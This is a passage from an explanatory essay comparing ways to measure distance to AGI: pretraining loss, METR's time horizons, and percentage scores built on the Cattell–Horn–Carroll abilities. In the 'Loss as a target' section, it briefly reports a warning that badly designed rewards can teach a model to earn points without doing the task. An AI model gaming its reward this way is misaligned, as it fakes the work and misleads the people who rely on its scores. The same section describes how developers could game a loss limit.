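Pachocki accepts, as Kaplan does, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity, but the two interpret this differently. If later training only brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, then o3's abilities were latent in a model with a loss of about 0.9, and loss measures a model's potential.

That view of how these systems work is reasonable, but it doesn't make loss a measure of distance to AGI. GPT-4 had nearly the same loss in 2023, and nobody could tell from that number how much better a reasoning model would be. To turn potential into a distance, we would need to know how much more capability later training can extract, which loss doesn't measure.

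### How much progress loss misses

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let researchers estimate how much progress happens at a constant loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model, meaning the model as it was after pretraining, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

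He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The release date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from loss. In simplified form,

ECI score = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The formula predicts that a model will score c points higher than one with the same loss released a year earlier. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. At a fixed loss, then, open-weight models improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

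The result partly supports both sides. The formula, which uses loss and release date, accounts for 90% of the variance in the index scores. But progress on the index would continue at about half the pace even if loss did not change.

The estimate rests on only nineteen models over 18 months, and its straight-line formula can't show whether gains at a fixed loss are starting to run out. Some of the 6.9 points may come from training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, which would raise scores more than ability. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Larger changes to the method, such as looking only at one company's models, could move the 52% figure more, though it stayed within the error bars of every variation he tried.

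### Loss as a target

Pachocki proposed loss partly as a basis for limits on AI development. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they understood their models better. Based on the table, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn points without doing the task. Lorica also relays Kaplan's concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would very probably be smaller than that, because companies would put more effort into later training once pretraining was limited.

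A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the text.

Smaller tricks might be harder to spot. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.76 and moves 5% of its probability at every step to nonsense tokens that never appear in the test. Each correct token then has 95% of its former probability, which raises the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.81. That increase is about a third of the difference between GPT-4's loss and the original 0.76. The developer can remove the nonsense tokens whenever someone uses the model.

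This is an unusual form of Goodhart's law, because the reward is for a bad score. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, such as the ECI, with other kinds of evidence. Those tests do reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

### The choice of text

OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it kept out of the training data. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Newer models train more heavily on code, so they would get better at predicting it even if they had improved less at predicting other text, and the recent fall in loss would exaggerate their general progress. thezvi doubts this explanation but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

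Ivanov tested a version of this worry by measuring loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and switching between them hardly changed his 52%. This is good evidence that code can stand in for other text when comparing recent open-weight models, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's curve, which goes back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

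Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total surprise of 80 on a page, but one reads the page as 100 tokens and the other as 80. Their losses are 0.8 and 1.0, even though they predicted the page equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens per page and more surprise per token. Without a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide some improvement.

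Companies can avoid the problem by sharing a test. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, he suggests bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens.

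Even with a better comparison, predicting text well would not be the same as being right. Researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. On a text that repeats a popular misconception, the model that gives the misconception a higher probability will have the lower loss.

### Ranking without a distance

Loss can rank base models if they are tested on the same text and the scores don't depend on the tokenizer. It can also help rank finished models whose later training was similar. These comparisons are useful, and may remain so for longer than most benchmarks.

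A distance also needs an end point, and the only one that loss provides is its floor, which is unknown. Loss fell by 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. OpenAI would have covered 59% of the distance if the floor were 0.6, but only 33% if it were 0.3. Pachocki adds that near the floor, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a fall of 0.01 would always be the same reduction in surprise, but the gain in ability would depend on how close the loss was to the floor.

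Finding the floor wouldn't tell us the distance to AGI either, because reaching it isn't the same as reaching AGI. A model at the floor would predict OpenAI's code as well as anything could, but it might still be unable to keep learning from new experience, which Hassabis counts among the unsolved problems. Another model might outperform people at most valuable work, which is OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, with a loss well above the floor. No definition of AGI discussed so far specifies a loss. Adding one would be difficult, because any value that GPT-4.5 reached and o3 did not would put GPT-4.5, the weaker system, closer to AGI.

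## Task length as the single score

If AI systems complete longer tasks as they improve, the length of those tasks, measured in hours of human work, could serve as a score. Hours are easier to understand than a loss of 0.76 or an ECI score of 162.5 because people know how long a working day is. Hours also have a real zero, which the ECI lacks.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale of this kind in 2023. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, such as one minute or one month.

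*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), credits Ngo's proposal and measures something similar, though on a much narrower range of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since competed for the highest score on METR's chart, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, so Goodhart's law is a concern here too.

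### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from about a second to about 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

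A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks in a later suite and used an expert's figure instead.

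Each model then attempts every task several times, inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its actions. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t,

expected success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the ECI formula with ln h in place of the model's capability and ln t in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the scores, whereas METR uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for it. When t equals h, the expected success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

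The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually work several times faster. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can run for 12 hours on its own.

### One model at 50% and 80%

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was almost 11 times the 80% horizon, while the usual ratio among the models in the 2025 paper was about five.

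The formula for the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so these two figures imply a slope of about 0.58. At that slope, the model should complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 4 hours 49 minutes.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

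In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written when a new model topped the chart, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar because he considers reliability the main weakness of these systems. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, largely agrees. In a note for METR (2026), he says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. With the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is not reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

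A model can also succeed on more tasks and get a lower score, because the score is read from a fitted curve. METR (2026) took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

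### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR revised its suite in January 2026. It now had 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these 31 and used estimates for the rest. The revision changed the horizons of models that METR had already tested:

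| Model | 50% horizon on first suite, minutes | 50% horizon on revised suite, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so growth looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones, so the two suites don't measure quite the same thing.

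Even the larger suite soon had too few hard tasks. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. It then corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by redrawing tasks and attempts at random and fitting the curve again. When a model fails only a few long tasks, the result depends heavily on whether those few are in the draw. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was far beyond anything METR had tested. In May METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

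METR's November 2026 update uses new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from the earlier figure of one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would instead be a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures may not be on the same scale because METR changed the tasks in between.

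### What METR finds hard to measure

Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of labor. The human attempts in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours altogether. Three attempts at each of 40 month-long tasks would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Timing a year-long task would take METR a year, and horizons would grow tenfold in that time if they doubled every 3.6 months.

Tasks that call for judgement pose a separate problem because software can't easily mark them as passed or failed, so there is no success rate to plot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless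 find that models are improving on work that is hard to score. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

METR has also tried measuring in dollars. A task's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% cut in time costs about $2,500 of human work. Six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This method gives credit for partial progress, so it doesn't need a pass mark, but METR still has to be able to measure the improvement.

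### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If horizons keep doubling at a constant pace, the time until they reach a given length is

months = doubling time × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

A work month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings away. A work year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings away.

| Target | At a 3.6-month doubling | At a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
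| Work month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

If we count from November 2026, task length would reach one work month between late summer 2027 and spring 2028, and one work year between autumn 2028 and summer 2030. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach one work month between late 2028 and early 2031.

Errors in the starting point matter little. If the best models are at 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date is later by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the faster pace. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

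Suppose a 2,000-hour horizon counted as AGI. A model with a 27-hour horizon would have covered about 1.4% of the distance in hours. Measured in doublings from the one-hour horizon of March 2025, it would have covered 43%, because 27 hours is nearly five doublings from one hour and 2,000 hours is 11. Measured in doublings from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon between half a second and three seconds, it would have covered more than 70%. A count of doublings has no natural starting point, because repeatedly halving an hour never reaches zero.

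Doublings may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the models' successes and failures, as Epoch AI does for benchmarks, and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

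They see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line. A month-long project might be barely harder for AI than a week-long one, or much harder. Horizons could then rise sharply or stall even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

### Which length would count as AGI

Ngo's scale doesn't specify which value of t counts as AGI, and the usual definitions of AGI don't mention task length. A threshold of one month would cover many self-contained projects, but a year or more would be closer to the work in responsible jobs, where people have to deal with the consequences of their early decisions.

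Kwa doubts that such long horizons have a clear meaning yet. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Most months-long human work involves collaboration, but METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with people, so results on them can't show which meaning is right.

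Some argue that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, and its success rate would never fall to 50%. If so, the doublings must come faster and faster for AGI to arrive on any particular date, since a horizon that doubles at a constant pace is always finite.

A small difference in how quickly the doublings speed up has a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 36 months (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + …). The total would be 72 months if each took 5% less time, and 18 months if each took 20% less. Kwa calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on the rate of acceleration. He says that varying this rate in one well-known forecasting model moves the arrival of an AI that can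 automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

The drop in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months could be the start of such a curve. It could also be a one-time speedup when reasoning models arrived, which is the pattern Epoch AI found fit best.

The premise is also questionable, because people tested the same way would not have infinite horizons. On the longer tasks in METR's first suite, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa says many attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Even so, a single professional's chance of finishing a ten-year project must be well below 100%, and a machine could match most people without being able to finish everything. If the standard were an ordinary professional, the end point would be finite and the trend wouldn't have to steepen.

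### Software and everything else

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Marcus objects that the chart therefore provides little evidence about general intelligence. He doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

METR's own research supports part of this objection. It found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

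METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, from lower levels. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter but doubles at the same pace, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at a 3.6-month doubling time and almost four years at seven months. The date of AGI would then depend on the slowest field that the definition includes.

### Length, difficulty and knowledge

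A task can take a person a long time because it is difficult, because it is tedious, or because the person has to look up things a specialist would know. These differences matter for machines, because a model that has read most public programming manuals may save a person an afternoon of looking things up and still be unable to plan an afternoon's work.

How long a task takes depends on how much the person already knows about the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, because the people it pays know little about a task beforehand. If the same ratio held in general, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who knew the project well.

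In some fields, a task's length hardly predicts how difficult it is for models. When METR tested models on video-understanding tasks, the time people needed had little to do with whether the models succeeded. Similarly, OpenAI found that in a set of freelance programming jobs, models were no less likely to succeed at the higher-paid ones. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

On METR's own suite, task length predicts difficulty well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is flat. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the scores nearly matched METR's horizons. This is good evidence that METR's chart tracks a real improvement at these tasks. But it also suggests that the time horizon is much like other capability indexes, with a scale labelled in hours. Those hours can be taken literally only where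 longer tasks are also harder.

### The choice of tasks and people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed are a small, biased sample. METR has acknowledged that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models do worse when people judge the whole result than they do on automatic tests alone.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's score. About 15% of METR's revised suite was public, and without those tasks Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

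A different pool of tasks can give a very different answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's through the middle of these two ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The March figures, 23% and 13%, give about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of roughly five months, not so different from METR's. This is a rough calculation from two points, though. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at 80% success between June and October and finds much slower growth than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

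METR defends the score by saying that its main result was always the rate of growth. If every task length were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding the uncertainty in human times to the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after ten hours shows that the task takes longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

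The defence works only if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. METR estimated the length of most of its long tasks without timing anyone, and if those estimates are systematically too high, recent growth looks faster than it was. Growth could also look slower than it was if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

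## Scores given as a percentage of the way to AGI

Capability indexes, loss and time horizons all lack an agreed value at which AGI begins. Some researchers therefore start by listing the abilities that an AGI must have. They choose tests for each ability and call full marks 100%, so that any lower score is a percentage of the way to AGI.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known score of this kind. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, the critic of METR's chart. The paper defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in each.

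The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as mentally rotating a shape, at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines, left out physical skills, and gave each ability 10% of the total score to reward breadth.

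Many of the test items are easy for people. A tester might ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, which letter is missing from "do_r", or which of two notes is higher. Others require calculus, or recognizing that a question wrongly implies Napoleon fought a campaign in South Africa. The test consists of task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can mark a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

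GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The points break down as follows, with a maximum of 10 for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
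| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 points came from reasoning and mathematics.

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information. Typical items are recalling a grocery list from an earlier session or applying a formatting rule that a user explained last week. Models can hold a lot of text in their context windows, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a workaround. It takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

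No 2026 model appears to have a published score. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses the 2025 results for its frontier model. The 57% is GPT-5's score, and that model is more than a year old. Newer models couldn't beat it through better mathematics or writing, because GPT-5 already had full marks in both.

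### Averages that penalise weak abilities

Adding up points lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another, a property decision theorists call compensability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and that this amnesia would severely limit what it could do.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and proposes a stricter way to combine the same ten scores. It uses a family of averages called generalized means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

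Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

p controls how much strong scores can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s₁, 1/s₂ and so on. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

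Suppose a model scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10, or 81%. Its geometric mean is 0%, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. If the tenth score rises to 10%, the arithmetic mean goes up by a single point, but the other averages change a lot:

| Average | Nine scores of 90%, one of 0% | Nine scores of 90%, one of 10% |
|---|---|---|
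| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 81% | 82% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 72% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 50% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |

A model with 57% on every ability would score 57% on all four averages.

Fourati's coherence-based score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It is about 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.) The model with nine scores of 90% and one of 0% would get about a third.

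When p is negative, a score of exactly zero makes the formula divide by zero. Fourati replaces each zero with the equivalent of 0.0001%, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and not 0%. If the replacement were 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39%. A memory test with a few dozen questions couldn't show whether a model's true score was 0.0001% or 1%, because a model that could answer one question in a hundred would usually get them all wrong.

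The choice of average also changes how much a given improvement seems to matter. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, about 7% of the remaining distance. The geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, almost half the remaining distance.

Fourati supports the stricter score, 24%, by noting that it is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its makers made the questions. GPT-5 could just as well have scored 58% on an easier benchmark.

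A better argument for a strict average is that a weak ability can hold back the others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst component. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no memory storage, so that weakness doesn't hold it back on short, self-contained problems. It probably would on a month-long project. The right value of p therefore depends on the work.

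The same choice of how to combine scores arises within each ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning is the sum of its points for five narrower abilities, with full marks for deduction and none for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the five instead, the reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%.

### A profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving AI systems and a sample of adults the same tasks. A system's score on each of ten faculties would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The scores would not be combined into a total, so there is no need to choose how to average them. Google DeepMind's earlier levels of AGI also used percentiles of human performance.

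Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once. The tasks should be private, so models can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.

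Burnell and colleagues want a profile because they expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will fail at some things most people can do. A profile shows where that weakness is, which helps developers fix it and helps explain the system's failures.

They also criticise earlier measures, including Hendrycks and colleagues' score, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Such comparisons matter because typical well-educated adults might not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test, which is more than a college education guarantees. An adult who had forgotten calculus would lose 2 points, and one who couldn't tell which of two notes was higher would lose 1. If typical well-educated adults scored 85%, for example, GPT-5 would be closer to them than its score of 57% suggests.

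Equal gains in percentile can reflect unequal gains in ability. If an ability follows a bell curve, a system that rises from the 89th percentile to the 99th has improved more than four times as much as one that rises from the 50th to the 60th. Percentiles also can't show how far a system is above the best person in the sample.

The framework is so far only a plan, and the three systems the paper profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build more.

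### Points that are not equal steps

Describing a system as "halfway to AGI" makes sense only if every percentage point represents the same amount of progress. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that putting two tests on the same scale doesn't make their units equal. Nothing shows that a gain of 0.05 on a legal test is the same improvement as a gain of 0.05 on a mathematics test.

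Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give planning one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues, for example, don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without speed, GPT-5 would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%. If memory storage counted double, it would have 57 out of 110, or 52%. Changes like these affect the score much less than the choice of average does.

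The work needed to gain a point varies more. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the gaps in GPT-5's profile by the kind of advance needed to close them. Khoja also co-authored the AGI score. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close gaps worth 32 of the 43 missing points. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Hearing may have lagged only because the large companies gave it a low priority.

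Another 10 of the missing points are for memory storage, which they expect to require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. The last missing point is for general knowledge. By this analysis, a company could gain 32 points without a new idea and then be stuck at 89 or 90%.

### Human tests taken by machines

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities vary together in people, and machines might not follow the same pattern. Reynolds argues that testers can still use the theory's list of abilities to avoid examining only one kind of task. Machines don't need to have the same ten abilities for this to work, but treating a machine's score as a measure of one of those abilities requires further evidence.

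Language models share a general factor, but Reynolds notes that the four broad abilities Ilić and Gignac looked for beneath it didn't form an interpretable pattern. Krakauer provisionally found that the general factor shrank once reasoning models arrived, which suggests it may not be stable.

GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory, which includes repeating and rearranging short lists, and none for reasoning. This combination would be odd in a person. In people, limits on working memory also limit reasoning, so a test of one is evidence about the other. A language model has the whole list in its input, and its ability to repeat the list seems to be little evidence of how well it can reason.

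Reynolds also describes a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The study didn't test ability, but it shows that a questionnaire can give fairly consistent results and still rank models in the wrong order.

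Testers must also decide which tools a machine may use. Hendrycks and colleagues rule out external tools in the memory tests, since looking something up isn't remembering it. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that this rule is arbitrary, because GPT-5 was allowed to use chain-of-thought reasoning, which also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic.

Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. But they concede that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures memory. A model that kept good notes between sessions might get several points for memory storage under one rule and none under the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that the theory fixes the list of abilities, but testers must still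 decide how to adapt the tests, treat memory and combine the results.

### Years and work

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, a gain of a little over one point a month. At that pace, gaining the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years from August 2025, or until early 2029. Khoja's forecast is similar. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

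Extrapolating each ability separately gives a very different answer. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained no points between the two models, so at the same pace they would never reach 10. Of the 30 points gained, 10 were in mathematics and in reading and writing, which are now at their maximum scores. The overall pace is therefore a poor guide to future progress. Khoja's forecast depends on a judgement that the memory problem is solvable, and that judgement can't be derived from the percentage.

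The percentage doesn't indicate how much work a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level cognition and doesn't directly predict automation. A model with GPT-5's profile, which scores 57%, might be very useful to someone who needs a contract summarised, but much less useful to someone who needs an assistant to remember what a client said in March. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to practical work, and that companies should test a system on the actual job before deploying it.

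### The authors' defence

Khoja and Hiscott's best argument is that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by the term. If one forecaster says two years and another says ten, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the technology or about the definition. A detailed list of tasks gives them the same thing to forecast. The list also stays the same as machines improve, whereas informal standards for AGI have tended to shift. Critics who dislike the weights can change them and recalculate, because Khoja and Hiscott published the points for each ability.

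Hendrycks and colleagues also put less weight on the total score than the headlines suggest. They provide it for convenience, warn that it could mislead, and recommend reporting the profile of scores as well.

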